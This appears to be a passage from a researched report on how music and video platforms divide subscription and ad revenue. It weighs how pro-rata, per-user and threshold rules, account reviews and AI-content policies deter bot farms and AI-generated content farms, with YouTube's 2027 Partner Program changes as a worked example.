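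A second announcement suggests that AI music reaches many real listeners. According to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But a single track was enough to count, and even a very accurate detector could produce this result by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-made track in 1,000 would find "AI music" in 57% of libraries that contained 850 tracks, all human-made. The finding therefore depends on the detector's error rate, which the announcement doesn't give.

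In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI tracks whose uploaders had used fake plays and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting the unplayed tracks saves storage but doesn't free up royalties, because those tracks weren't earning any.

Spotify has removed 75 million tracks it identified as AI slop or spam and keeps another 50 million out of its recommendations (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). The number of tracks is a poor guide to the money at stake, because most of these tracks may have had hardly any plays.

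### Division rules that make fraud unprofitable

Bots and the methods for detecting them keep adapting to each other, so Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, looked for division rules under which fake plays lose money even if nobody detects them. They compared pro-rata and per-user division with two alternatives. An equal split divides each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists that person played, regardless of how often they played each one. Scaled per-user division, which the researchers invented, takes a larger commission from people who listen little.

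| Property | Pro-rata | Per-user | Equal split | Scaled per-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-proof: adding fake subscribers can't earn more than their fees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery-proof: changing what some subscribers play can't earn more than those subscribers' fees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sybil-proof: an artist can't gain by splitting into several names | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
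| Strongly Sybil-proof: the same holds even if the plays come from different subscribers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engagement monotone: an artist's pay doesn't fall when their plays rise and nobody else's do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pigou-Dalton consistent: pay doesn't fall when an artist's plays are spread more evenly among listeners | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The equal split shows why the third property matters. If a subscriber plays three artists, each gets a third of the payout. If one of those artists divides the same plays between two names, the payout is split four ways and that artist gets half.

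In scaled per-user division, each subscriber's contribution to artists is:

the smaller of: the full fee, or γ × the subscriber's plays

The platform chooses γ, an amount per play, so that contributions add up to the total it has promised to pay out. It then divides each subscriber's contribution among the artists that subscriber played. In the example with a two-thirds payout, each ordinary subscriber contributes $6.63 and the bot contributes its full $10. The farm gets exactly its fee back, so it gains nothing from running the bot. Per-user division is slightly harsher on the farm, which loses $3.33.

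A platform might accept the weaker deterrent because pay per play then varies less between artists. Under per-user division, an artist receives the whole $6.67 from someone who plays a single track in a month, but only two thirds of a cent per play from someone who plays 1,000. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can keep this gap within a fixed limit. When they applied the rules to the listening histories of about 583,000 people, the scaled version came closest to equal pay per play among the three fraud-proof rules.

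People disagree about whether equal pay per play is fair. Dimont argues for per-user division in a law journal and wants royalties to reward artists "for generating fans, not streams". By that standard, an artist with 1,000 occasional listeners should earn more than an artist who gets the same number of plays from ten obsessive listeners.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that, under pro-rata division, finding the group of artists that could have gained most from fake accounts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and a real platform can also use payment details and connection records, which the model leaves out.

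### The case for keeping pro-rata division

Yu accepts that per-user division is immune to this kind of fraud but argues that pro-rata division isn't as fragile as it looks. Each fake play lowers the value of all plays, including the cheat's own, so at some point another bot costs more than it earns. How far things go depends on how many plays a bot can make before the platform notices, and on what Yu calls the fraud premium:

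fraud premium = (cost of a bot − payout from its fee) ÷ payout from its fee

V = (undetected plays per bot − average plays per subscriber) ÷ (average plays per subscriber × fraud premium)

In Yu's model, total plays can't exceed V times the number of real plays, and if V is 1 or less, nobody gains by cheating. Suppose a bot costs $12 a month, with $10 for the subscription and $2 for the fraud service, and the platform pays out $6.67 of the subscription. The fraud premium is then 0.8. If ordinary subscribers play 100 tracks and the platform catches any bot that plays more than 200, V is 1.25, so fake plays can't exceed a quarter of real ones. If bots can reach 1,000 plays undetected, V is 11.25, and the limit rises to more than ten fake plays for every real one. A limit that high offers little protection, and Smith's bots may have averaged about 8,100 plays.

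Under the formula, the platform can reduce fraud if it detects bots at lower volumes or makes each bot more expensive, for example by verifying subscribers' identities.

A platform can also combine the two division rules, dividing part of the payout pro rata and the rest per user. Yu finds that fraud is then unprofitable if the pro-rata part is no larger than about 1 ÷ V, which allows 80% pro rata in the first case above but only 9% in the second. *user centric revisited* also favours hybrids, and notes that the collecting societies that license music already use them.

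Yu also argues that fraud can make payments fairer, because it moves money from popular artists to those with the fewest plays. In the model, though, the artists with the fewest plays are the ones who cheat. On a large platform that anyone can join, only those who would otherwise earn almost nothing cheat, a description that also fits a payout farm with no real listeners.

A stronger defence of pro-rata division is that it can keep some artists from leaving. In *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model a service whose artists can leave if they would earn more elsewhere. In the two-subscriber example, artist A earns $18 under pro-rata division and $10 under per-user division. If A could make $12 by selling directly to fans, per-user division would drive A away, and the subscriber who played only A would probably leave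 too. Pro-rata division can also drive artists away. It pays B only $2, so B would leave if B could make $5 elsewhere.

The better rule therefore depends on whether the artists who are hardest to keep have heavy or light listeners. Alaei and colleagues find that the platform and the artists can both prefer pro-rata division, even though it makes light listeners subsidise heavy ones. They also show in an appendix that the two rules would pay artists the same if the service charged per play instead of a flat fee.

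By contrast, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, find "powerful arguments" for per-user division, though they note that Lei found the opposite in a simple model with two artists. They suggest that pro-rata division made sense when services couldn't yet divide money by each subscriber's plays. None of these models can show which rule is better for a particular service, but a service can calculate last month's payments under both rules from data it already has.

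### Who gains and loses from per-user division

In the listening histories that Ghosh and colleagues used, artists with high pay per play under the fraud-proof rules typically had infrequent listeners, while those with low pay per play had avid ones. Switching from pro-rata division would therefore benefit an artist whose fans play a few albums a month, at the expense of one whose fans leave music on all day. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite a 2017 study by Muikku in which the difference between the rules was larger for artists with fewer plays. This is to be expected, because the pay of an artist with three listeners depends heavily on what else those three play.

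These simulations hold listening habits fixed, so they can't show how artists would respond. Per-user division rewards artists whose listeners play little else, so an artist could ask fans to avoid playing other music. SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, began paying some of them per user in 2021, but their audiences may differ from those of the stars who dominate larger services.

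Switching from pro-rata to per-user division also changes the income of farms with real audiences. Suppose a subscription video service's average subscriber watches 1,000 clips a month, while the example farm's viewers each watch 5,000. After the switch, each of their views earns the farm a fifth as much, so its monthly revenue falls from $3,000 to $600, barely enough to cover production. An honest animator with the same viewers would lose the same share of revenue. If the farm's viewers watched less than average, the switch would increase its income.

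Per-user division protects strongly against fake subscribers but only incidentally against AI slop. If a real subscriber spends half an evening watching AI-generated cat videos, their creator gets half of that evening's money whether the platform divides revenue per user or from a common pool.

### Accounts that cost the farm nothing

The protection against bots assumes that the farm pays for each account. If it instead hijacks one of the hundred real subscribers and adds 10,000 plays, it earns $500 under pro-rata division (with all the money paid out) and $9.90 under per-user division. Per-user division cuts the gain by 98%, but the farm still profits because the victim paid the fee. At that rate, a thousand hijacked accounts would bring in $9,900 a month.

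Pro-rata division also spreads the loss across all artists, while under per-user division the victim's favourite artists lose almost everything that person would have paid them. This could matter a great deal to a small band with 50 subscribers. The table's definition of bribery-proof doesn't cover this case because it only limits the gain to one fee per account, which is still a profit for someone who didn't pay the fee.

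Free trials and stolen payment cards create a similar gap. The platform can close much of it by dividing only money it has received and holding each payment until the card company can no longer reverse it. Likewise, if a family plan costs $18 for six accounts, the service should divide $3 per account, not the $10 a single subscriber pays.

Free listeners pay no fee, and Ghosh and colleagues leave them out of their model. A service could divide the advertising revenue from each free listener among the artists that person heard, but there would be no fixed fee to limit fraud. Suppose a free account plays an ad after every five tracks and advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads. If a bot plays 10,000 tracks, advertisers pay $20 for 2,000 ads that no person heard. The farm would get $13.33 of that from an account that cost nothing.

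Per-user division therefore offers little protection on platforms that earn most of their revenue from advertising, such as TikTok and Facebook, or in the ad-funded pool for YouTube Shorts. These platforms still have to detect fake views and refund advertisers.

### Spotify's minimum and its charges for fake plays

Spotify still divides royalties pro rata but has restricted which tracks qualify. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make the threshold harder to game, according to its *Track monetization eligibility*.

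Tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays a year account for about 0.5% of all plays and earned an average of 2 cents a month, according to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*. Hypebot's *Spotify is now calculating royalties differently. How will it affect you?* puts their combined royalties at $40 million a year. Spotify divides this money among the other tracks, which raises their pay by about 0.5%, so an artist who earned $10,000 a year gets an extra $50.

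The minimum is partly meant to stop people from uploading huge numbers of tracks that each earn a little, according to Rolling Stone India. At 2 cents a month, a song that costs 8 cents to generate would pay for itself in four months, and 100,000 such songs would bring in $2,000 a month. Under the minimum, these songs would earn nothing, and no one would have to decide whether AI made them.

A minimum play count does much less against bots, which can lift a track over any published minimum. At the rate Smith's bots reached in 2023, a year of plays could take about 240,000 songs past 1,000 plays on each of four services. The secret listener requirement is a small obstacle to someone with 10,000 accounts.

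Yu argues that the minimum play count can make fraud worse. If it is low, cheats already exceed it and change nothing. If it is slightly higher than the number of plays they would otherwise reach, they buy just enough extra plays to qualify, and all artists end up worse off. This is a fair warning about bots, but Yu treats each track as a separate artist, so the model leaves out a farm that relies on a few real plays for each of 100,000 songs.

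The minimum also treats honest artists unevenly. Someone with ten songs that each get 900 plays a year earns nothing, while someone with one song that gets 9,000 plays earns $27 at 0.3 cents a play. The sum is small, but the first artist may reasonably resent losing it to people who earn far more.

Spotify also charges labels and distributors for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy*. Hypebot reports a charge of around $10. At 0.3 cents a play, a track needs more than 3,300 plays to earn that much, so spreading fake plays thinly over many songs becomes expensive if Spotify detects them. The charge gives distributors a reason to drop customers they suspect of fraud. It could also hurt an honest artist whose promoter used bots without telling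 them.

### Rain, static and silence

Uploaders of noise recordings can exploit payment per play without committing fraud. Eight hours of rain sounds produces 960 plays when split into 30-second tracks, but 160 when split into tracks the length of a three-minute song. Spotify complained that uploaders were flooding streaming services with interchangeable noise recordings for this reason. In 2024 it began requiring noise tracks to be at least two minutes long, and it planned to pay only a fraction of the music rate for them, according to Fortune (2023). The rules cover white noise, nature sounds, machine noises, sound effects, wordless ASMR (soft sounds meant to relax the listener) and silence.

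Someone who plays half-minute rain tracks through eight hours of sleep generates 960 plays, which the two-minute minimum cuts to 240. If Spotify also paid a fifth of the music rate for those plays, the night would earn as much as 48 songs. Dividing each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played would protect other subscribers' fees, but the rain would still take money from the sleeper's favourite bands. If the sleeper played 20 songs that day and 960 half-minute rain tracks that night, the rain would take 98% of that day's share of the fee.

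Paying a lower rate for noise requires someone to decide what counts as noise. A recording of a rainforest is on the list, but a composer might use the same sounds in a slow piece of ambient music, and both the artist and the service have a financial stake in how that piece is classified.

### Paying more for some artists' plays

Artist-centric payment extends this idea by weighting plays before dividing the money pro rata. In a version that Deezer and Universal Music Group announced in September 2023, plays count double for artists who have at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners. Plays that the listener actively chose get another boost, and the scheme excludes noise recordings from the pool.

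If half of all plays qualify for double weight and the rest count once, the qualifying plays take two thirds of the money. Each is then worth a third more than before, and each of the others a third less. A singer with 450 devoted listeners would earn a third less per play, even though all of those fans are real.

The weights hinder farms that rely on autoplay or a few bots, but a large bot network can easily meet the conditions. If 500 bot accounts each play ten tracks a day, their 150,000 monthly plays are enough to give 150 invented artists 1,000 plays each from 500 listeners. The bots can also search for the songs by name, which makes the plays look deliberate. Artist-centric payment therefore works against junk with few listeners, but unlike per-user division, it doesn't stop a bot from earning more than its subscription fee.

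### Paid memberships and tips

When fans pay creators directly, there is no shared pool from which someone could take money by faking attention. YouTube keeps 30% of tips, so a farm that tips itself $10 gets back $7. The remaining risk is stolen cards. A thief may accept getting $7 from a $10 tip charged to someone else's card, so the platform should delay payment long enough to reverse fraudulent tips.

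The example farm would need 857 members paying $5 a month, of which it would keep $3.50, to replace its $3,000. That is only one member for every 35,000 monthly views, but people who swipe past a slideshow rarely know who posted it. The farm would have to make viewers care about the account, and it could do so dishonestly. Posts featuring the AI-generated child with a painting or the invented amputee would be effective appeals for donations. Direct payment therefore shifts a farm's effort from producing volume to deceiving a few generous people, each of whom loses more.

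Honest creators often can't live on payments from fans, and channel memberships bring in little more than 1% of what YouTube pays out. Fans pay for a personality they feel close to, or for extras such as private chats. Viewers who needed a plumber's video only once have little reason to join the channel, and children and people with little money can't pay for what they watch. Local news is also hard to fund this way, because residents benefit from a reporter who watches the council whether or not they subscribe.

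A platform can pay for this kind of work from a pool and still get some of the protection that direct payment offers. For example, it could let each subscriber assign $2 of their monthly fee to creators by name, and divide the rest by plays. A bot account that paid $10 would control only its own $2 of the assigned money, and the plumber might get some money from grateful people who would never have bought a membership. Many subscribers wouldn't bother to choose, so the platform would need a rule for the unassigned money. If it divided that money pro rata, bot farms would still have a reason to operate.

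## Setting entry thresholds and checking applicants

A platform has to decide who gets a share of the money before it can apply any rule for dividing it. Most platforms set an entry threshold, such as a number of subscribers or hours watched, and pay nothing for views an account gets before reaching it. Because reaching the threshold takes time, owners have a reason to avoid losing an account that has passed. A threshold also spares the platform from reviewing millions of accounts that would earn a few cents, and it gives reviewers some past work to look at, though it doesn't measure the quality of that work.

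### YouTube's rules from 2012 to 2023

In April 2012, YouTube opened its partner program to all uploaders in 20 countries, who could join by successfully monetizing one video. Five years later, YouTube (2017) began requiring partners' channels to have 10,000 lifetime views before it would run ads on their videos, and announced that it would review each new applicant who reached that threshold. It said the threshold gave it enough information to judge a channel while barely affecting aspiring creators.

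That rule lasted nine months. A channel could pass it with one popular clip, even a stolen one. Google (2018) told advertisers that it would stop basing acceptance "purely on views". The new rule required 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months. At an average of four minutes per view, a channel needs 60,000 views a year to reach 4,000 hours.

YouTube (2018) said the higher standard would keep spammers and impersonators from earning money. It applied the rule to existing members too, and the study of that cut-off found that channels removed from the scheme probably uploaded less afterwards. YouTube acknowledged that size alone couldn't show whether a channel was suitable, so it said it would keep using other signals, such as spam flags and strikes for breaking its rules.

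In 2023, YouTube began letting Shorts creators qualify with 10 million views in 90 days instead of 4,000 hours of watch time. That June, it also opened a lower tier that let smaller creators earn money from their fans but gave them no share of advertising revenue, Fortune reported.

### The terms of February 2027

The next big change takes effect on 1 February 2027. The table is based on Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules* and on YouTube's announcement, reprinted in Newsshooter's *YouTube Updates its Partner Program* (2026).

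| | Until 31 January 2027 | From 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| To start sharing ad and Premium revenue | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 hours in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | 1,000 subscribers, plus 8,000 hours in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days |
| To keep earning from the Shorts pool | No minimum | 10 million Shorts views in the past 90 days, checked every month |
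| To count as active | A video or post in the past six months | 1,000 hours in a year, 1 million Shorts views in 90 days, or two long videos or five Shorts every 90 days |
| To receive tips and sell memberships | 500 subscribers and three uploads in 90 days, plus 3,000 hours in a year or 3 million Shorts views in 90 days | Unchanged |

Only engaged views count, meaning those in which the viewer stayed past the first seconds. YouTube's *What are qualified watch hours and Shorts views* (2026) also excludes loops and views of a Short shown as an ad. Channels can't combine the two routes, so one with 5,000 hours and 15 million Shorts views will qualify by neither (PPC Land, 2026).

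A farm gives up much less revenue by qualifying with long videos than with Shorts. At four minutes a view, reaching 8,000 watch hours takes 120,000 views, which would have earned about $276 at the median rate of $2.30 per thousand. Twenty million Shorts views would have earned $2,000 at the example farm's rate of 10 cents per thousand. A farm that could hold 5,000 people for four minutes with each long video would need only 24 videos to qualify. It could then earn from long videos with an audience of any size, as long as it uploaded at least two a quarter to count as active.

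### Why YouTube raised the bar, and who objects

In 2017 and 2018, YouTube said its thresholds protected against bad actors. That reason barely justifies the latest increase, because a reviewer learns little more from the second 4,000 watch hours than from the first. YouTube now cites the platform's growth. Its vice president Amjad Hanif added that lower thresholds would admit people who earn no meaningful income, such as creators with a few thousand views who make a few cents a month.

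PPC Land (2026) objects that a few thousand views is thousands of times less than 10 million. At 10 cents per thousand views, a channel just below the new Shorts minimum loses about $333 a month. At the rates AIR Media-Tech reports, it loses nearly $1,100 if all its viewers are in the United States and $27 if they are all in India. YouTube's $100 payout minimum already prevents payments of a few cents.

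One commenter quoted by PPC Land summed up Hanif's reasoning as "Your income is not meaningful enough, therefore you will have no income". Another said that YouTube shouldn't show ads on channels it considers too small to pay. YouTube reserves the right to show ads on those channels, according to its eligibility page, so it has a financial interest in a high threshold, whatever its other reasons for setting one.

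Existing members don't have to meet the new entry requirement, but the Shorts minimum applies to everyone. The Next Web's *YouTube just doubled the price of admission to its Partner Program* complains that the change falls entirely on people still waiting to get in, which is true only of the entry requirement. PPC Land (2026) reports that a college student whose only income comes from YouTube told the company that views are unpredictable and partly outside a creator's control. The PPC Land article says that a channel posting three Shorts a week can go from 4 million views in one quarter to 30 million in the next without changing anything.

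Cartoon Brew's *YouTube Is Doubling Its Monetization Threshold* predicts that independent animators will suffer most. Animation is slow to make, and a threshold in total hours favours people who publish often. Someone who releases one film a month needs 10,000 four-minute views per film to reach 8,000 hours in a year, while a daily vlogger needs about 330 per video. The Shorts minimum of ten million views in 90 days is similarly hard for creators who work in small languages, since it equals about seven views for every person in Estonia, for example.

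YouTube promises bonuses to creators below the minimum who tag products, win brand deals or join trends. It also expects to pay creators more in total in 2027 than in 2026, which can be true even if fewer creators share the money.

Who gains from the excluded channels' share depends on how YouTube fills the pool. YouTube's own example has 100 million views and a pool of $90,000. Suppose channels below the minimum supply 10 million of those views. If the pool stays the same, the remaining creators' rate rises from 40.5 to 45 cents per thousand views. If YouTube treats the excluded channels like those outside the program, the pool shrinks to $81,000, the rate doesn't change and creators as a group lose $4,050. PPC Land assumes the pool stays the same, which better fits YouTube's statement that its total investment in creators is unchanged.

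### The example farm under the new terms

The example farm's videos get 90 million views in 90 days. Spread evenly over 20 accounts, that is 4.5 million each, so from February none of the accounts earns anything from Shorts. The farm can respond by putting the same videos on fewer accounts.

| Accounts | Views per account in 90 days | Videos per account per day | Farm's monthly revenue | Monthly revenue from each account |
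|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the change | 4.5 million | 10 | $3,000 | $150 |
| 20, after it | 4.5 million | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| 9, after it | 10 million | 22 | $3,000 | $333 |
| 4, after it | 22.5 million | 50 | $3,000 | $750 |

With nine accounts, the farm recovers all its revenue, but it loses $333 a month instead of $150 if YouTube closes one of them. The loss lasts until the farm replaces the account or moves its videos to the other eight. Each of those would then post 25 videos a day, twice as many as the busiest account that Stanusch and colleagues monitored, and would be easy to notice.

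Nine accounts leave the farm no margin for bad luck. If one video in a thousand gets 4 million views and the rest get about 1,000 each, an account needs two hits in 90 days to reach 10 million, and has a 59% chance of getting them. With five accounts the chance rises to 87%, so the farm has a reason to merge its accounts further. An honest creator whose views vary as much usually has no other channels to merge.

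The 20 million entry rule makes accounts harder to replace. To qualify a new account, a farm with nine accounts has to give it 20 million of the quarter's 90 million views, which leaves enough to keep only seven others above the minimum. Those 20 million unpaid views would have earned $2,000, twice the cost of entry under the old rule. The monthly minimum also fixes a weakness in the old rule, which an account had to pass only once. Under that rule, a farm could lift a few accounts over the threshold at a time and then spread its videos across all of them.

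A farm that starts from nothing after February can bring in at most four accounts at once. It earns nothing for 90 days and then waits about a month for YouTube's review. By then it has spent about $2,400 on videos, which a single month's profit before account costs would repay. (New accounts may need longer to find viewers, as Rusnok's did.)

The threshold therefore doesn't make farming unprofitable by itself, but it makes the farm stake $2,400 on getting through the review and lasting afterwards. If the whole farm is accepted or rejected together, it breaks even when:

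chance of acceptance × months it lasts after acceptance = 1

If reviewers admit one in four such farms, an admitted farm has to survive for more than four months. Without a threshold, a farm could apply after its first few videos and lose almost nothing if rejected.

PPC Land argues that the entry rule filters out modest human channels more effectively than mass producers, who aim for the numbers it rewards. The arithmetic supports this as long as one account can post without limit. If YouTube paid for at most ten Shorts a day from each account, reaching 10 million views in 90 days would require an average of more than 11,000 per video. The example farm averages 5,000, and under the same lottery only about one of its 20 accounts would qualify at any time. A newsroom that publishes dozens of clips a day would need an exemption from the cap.

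The cutoff at 10 million views also gives a creator with 9.9 million a strong reason to post filler or buy views, since another 100,000 can bring in a whole month's income. A platform could instead leave each account's first million views in a quarter unpaid and pay for the rest. The farm would then lose 22% of its revenue with 20 accounts and 10% with nine. This is also gentler on honest creators than a cutoff, but it deters farms less.

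### The trade in established accounts

Making paid accounts harder to create also makes existing ones more valuable to buyers. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, at a median price of $157. About 9,000 were YouTube channels. The social media platforms prohibit such sales.

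*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed 4,641 YouTube channels advertised for sale on one marketplace. The asking prices totalled $160.4 million, but some were clearly unrealistic. Sales with a disclosed price, across all social media, totalled only $1.16 million, an average of $731 each. Within about five months, 1,024 of the YouTube channels had changed identity. These channels typically kept gaining subscribers, so most of their audience either didn't notice the change or didn't mind it.

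About 85% of the advertised channels were still online after 200 days, whether or not they had changed identity. Of the channels that had changed identity, 53% posted material on subjects that YouTube regulates, such as politics, health, gambling and cryptocurrency, though this material didn't necessarily break its rules. An AI model labelled 11% of all the channels that had changed identity as having AI-generated content, compared with 2% of a comparison group.

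The study tracked what the channels posted but not what YouTube paid them, so it can't show how many buyers were farming payouts. The prices are still concerning because an account bought for $731 would cost a farm much less than the $2,000 in unpaid views needed to qualify for payment, though many of the cheaper accounts probably don't qualify.

Exempting existing members adds to this risk, because a channel with 1,500 hours a year can keep earning from long videos on terms newcomers can't get. A platform can remove most of the resale value by tying the exemption to the payee and reviewing the channel again when the payee changes. Cuevas and colleagues also found that changes to a channel's handle, title and description came within about a day and a half of each other, and suggested watching for that pattern. A second review would delay payment to honest buyers, such as a company that takes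 over a magazine and its channel, but it needn't make them start again.

Buying followers weakens thresholds more directly. Cuevas and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $16.52 per thousand subscribers, so YouTube's subscriber requirement adds almost nothing to a farm's costs. The platform can ignore subscribers who never watch, but a real audience may also include many people who subscribed years ago and lost interest.

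### Identity, fees and human review

Platforms can check the applicant as well as the size of the audience. The most useful check links each account to the person who receives the money. YouTube requires a Google account protected by two-step verification and an account with AdSense, its payment service. Creators under 18 need a guardian to handle the payments, according to YouTube's page on earning money.

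Requiring identity and tax documents makes it harder for one person to collect payments under several names. It also exposes people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as a critic of a violent government or someone hiding from a former partner, and shuts out those who lack the right papers. A platform can reduce the harm by asking for documents only when money is due, letting creators publish under any name, and deleting the copies once it has checked them. It still has to keep the information it needs to pay people and comply with tax law, and a thief or a government may obtain that information.

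Limiting each person to one paid account, as Amazon does for authors, makes the identity check more effective. A farm can get around the limit by paying to use other people's names. If each person charges $50 a month, nine accounts cost $450, which leaves the example farm $1,950 before other account costs. The limit would also restrict a teacher with separate channels for maths and chemistry. It may be better to let people have several accounts but review them together. If reviewers judge a farm's nine accounts separately and wrongly accept one in ten such accounts, the farm has a 61% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the mistakes are independent.

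YouTube's human and automated reviewers look at the channel as a whole. If they disagree, several may have to review it, so the rules evidently leave room for judgment. A rejected creator can appeal within 21 days or reapply after 30 days, or after 90 if it isn't their first rejection. These waits do less harm to a content farm with many channels than to a creator who relies on one.

A platform can afford careful review if it has few enough applicants. Twenty minutes per channel at $15 an hour comes to $5, so checking all three million members once would cost $15 million, less than a thousandth of what YouTube pays out in a year. It isn't worth spending $5 to review an account that will earn 30 cents, but a low entry threshold can exclude such accounts. That threshold can be far below 20 million views.

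A compulsory subscription raises the cost of each account without anyone having to judge the account. Its effect depends on how much the account earns. X's $8 fee could make a farm unprofitable at X's low rates, but the example farm, whose nine accounts earn $3,000 a month, would pay only $72. The same fee would take all the earnings of a creator in India who makes $8 from a million monthly Shorts views. A platform could instead hold back the first $100 of earnings and return it after a year of good conduct, so nobody would have to pay in advance. But this would delay income for those who need it soonest, and a farm whose accounts each earn $333 a month could afford to lose the money.

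Country lists are the bluntest of these checks. A platform may need them where it can't make payments legally, but they are a poor defence against farms. YouTube's lower tier is open in India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand, where Koebler found people making AI images for Facebook's bonuses. It is closed in Pakistan, where he also found them, and in Bangladesh, Ghana and Ukraine. An honest beginner with 500 subscribers can take tips from fans on YouTube in Nigeria but not in Ghana. A farm outside Nigeria can get paid there through a local partner.

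## Rules and penalties for copied and AI-made content

An account that passes review can start posting copied or generated videos the next day, so platforms also restrict which content earns money. They can exclude anything made with AI from payment, exclude only copied or repetitive work, require creators to disclose AI use, or pay extra for human work.

| Rule | What the platform has to detect | How a farm can respond | Honest creators at risk |
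|---|---|---|---|
| No pay for AI-made content | Whether AI made the item, and how much of it | Strip out watermarks or add a token human part | People who use AI to translate or to speak for them |
| No pay for copied or repetitive content | Whether an item closely matches others, and who posted it first | Vary each video slightly | Teachers and reviewers with a fixed format |
| Compulsory disclosure | Enough undisclosed AI to make lying risky | Conceal AI use and replace any account the platform closes | Careful AI users whose viewers distrust the label |
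| Extra pay for human work | Whether a person really made the item | Pass off AI work as human | People who can't document how they worked |

A rule against copying needs the least information, because a platform can compare two videos without knowing what software produced either. Judging how someone made a single video is harder. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite research in which leading AI detectors were often less than 80% accurate and did worse in some languages than others. Chaimanowong notes that resizing or rotating an image can defeat a detector, and that a screenshot can remove the hidden marks AI companies add to their output.

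### YouTube's rule on inauthentic content

YouTube's main rule bans repetitive content. In July 2025 it changed the rule's name from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content", according to AI CERTs, an AI certification company. Some creators feared that YouTube would stop paying for AI-generated videos, clips and reactions. YouTube replied that it had always required "original" and "authentic" work, Weatherbed reported for The Verge. The new name is easy to misread, because a video can be inauthentic in YouTube's sense even if nobody has lied about who made it.

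A year later YouTube gave more detail. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists three kinds of content that can lose payment under guidance in force since 16 July 2026: repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content, and AI avatars discussing sensitive topics. Other AI videos can still earn money. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) adds that the policy applies to everyone in the Partner Program.

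According to *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026), YouTube says it was clarifying existing rules, not changing them. If so, a creator whose older videos fit one of the descriptions can't argue that those videos were acceptable at the time.

Software can count near-identical videos, but it can't easily detect when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. A charity's film about a real amputee may look much the same as a content farm's film about an invented one. Avatars are similarly hard to judge, because the same tool that lets a doctor answer health questions in a second language might be used by a content farm to present a fake doctor.

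YouTube has also demonetized channels that publish AI-generated movie trailers, according to a Deadline report cited by Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*.

YouTube requires creators to disclose some uses of AI, and it can now label videos whose creators haven't done so. According to RouteNote's *YouTube improves AI content labels*, creators can appeal some of these labels. Others are permanent, including those on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or carrying metadata that identifies them as fully generated. A content farm can avoid the permanent label by using another company's tool and deleting the metadata, so the label mostly applies to videos whose creators aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

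### Removed channels and creators who stay off camera

In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Termination goes further than demonetization because it removes the channel itself. The 4.7 billion views equal about 7% of the total on the 278 AI-only channels that Kapwing counted. YouTube was evidently willing to lose popular channels, but these averaged nearly 300 million views each, so their terminations are weak evidence of the risk to a farm that spreads its videos over many small accounts.

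YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about its accuracy and concern that Google might use the answers to train its own video models. The ratings reflect viewers' suspicions as well as the quality of the video, so someone may give a bad score to an animation carefully made by a person because its narrator sounds synthetic. The answers can help YouTube choose which channels to review, but they would be a poor basis for cutting creators' pay.

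Some human creators who never show their faces say YouTube's campaign against slop is hurting them too, and that its algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. Nobody seems to have counted the channels affected, and a fall in views can have other causes. If the complaint is right, winning a monetization appeal wouldn't help these creators much, because it would restore their eligibility for payment but not their lost views.

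People stay off camera for good reasons, such as privacy, disability or a subject that only requires showing their hands. A visible face is also weak evidence of a human creator, since AI can generate one. A reviewer could instead ask the creator for unedited footage or project files and an explanation of a few decisions in them.

### Meta's limits on copies

Meta's limits on the reach of copied content on Facebook also reduce what that content earns, but the cut has to be large to stop a low-cost operation. If Facebook paid the example farm's rates and halved its views, the farm's monthly revenue would fall from $3,000 to $1,500, and it would still clear $900 before account costs. It would lose money only if Facebook cut its views by more than 80%. Ending payment for copies would be more reliable, if Facebook recognised them.

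Meta's published results don't show whether copying pays less than it did before the change. Meta hasn't said how many of the 20 million impersonating accounts it removed in 2025 were earning money, and views of copies may have grown as fast as views of original Reels. A more useful figure would be the share of payments that went to copies before and after the change, measured by checking a random sample of paid posts.

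### AI music and subscription money

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that it was beginning to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's business with record companies, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that it was doing so because subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music".

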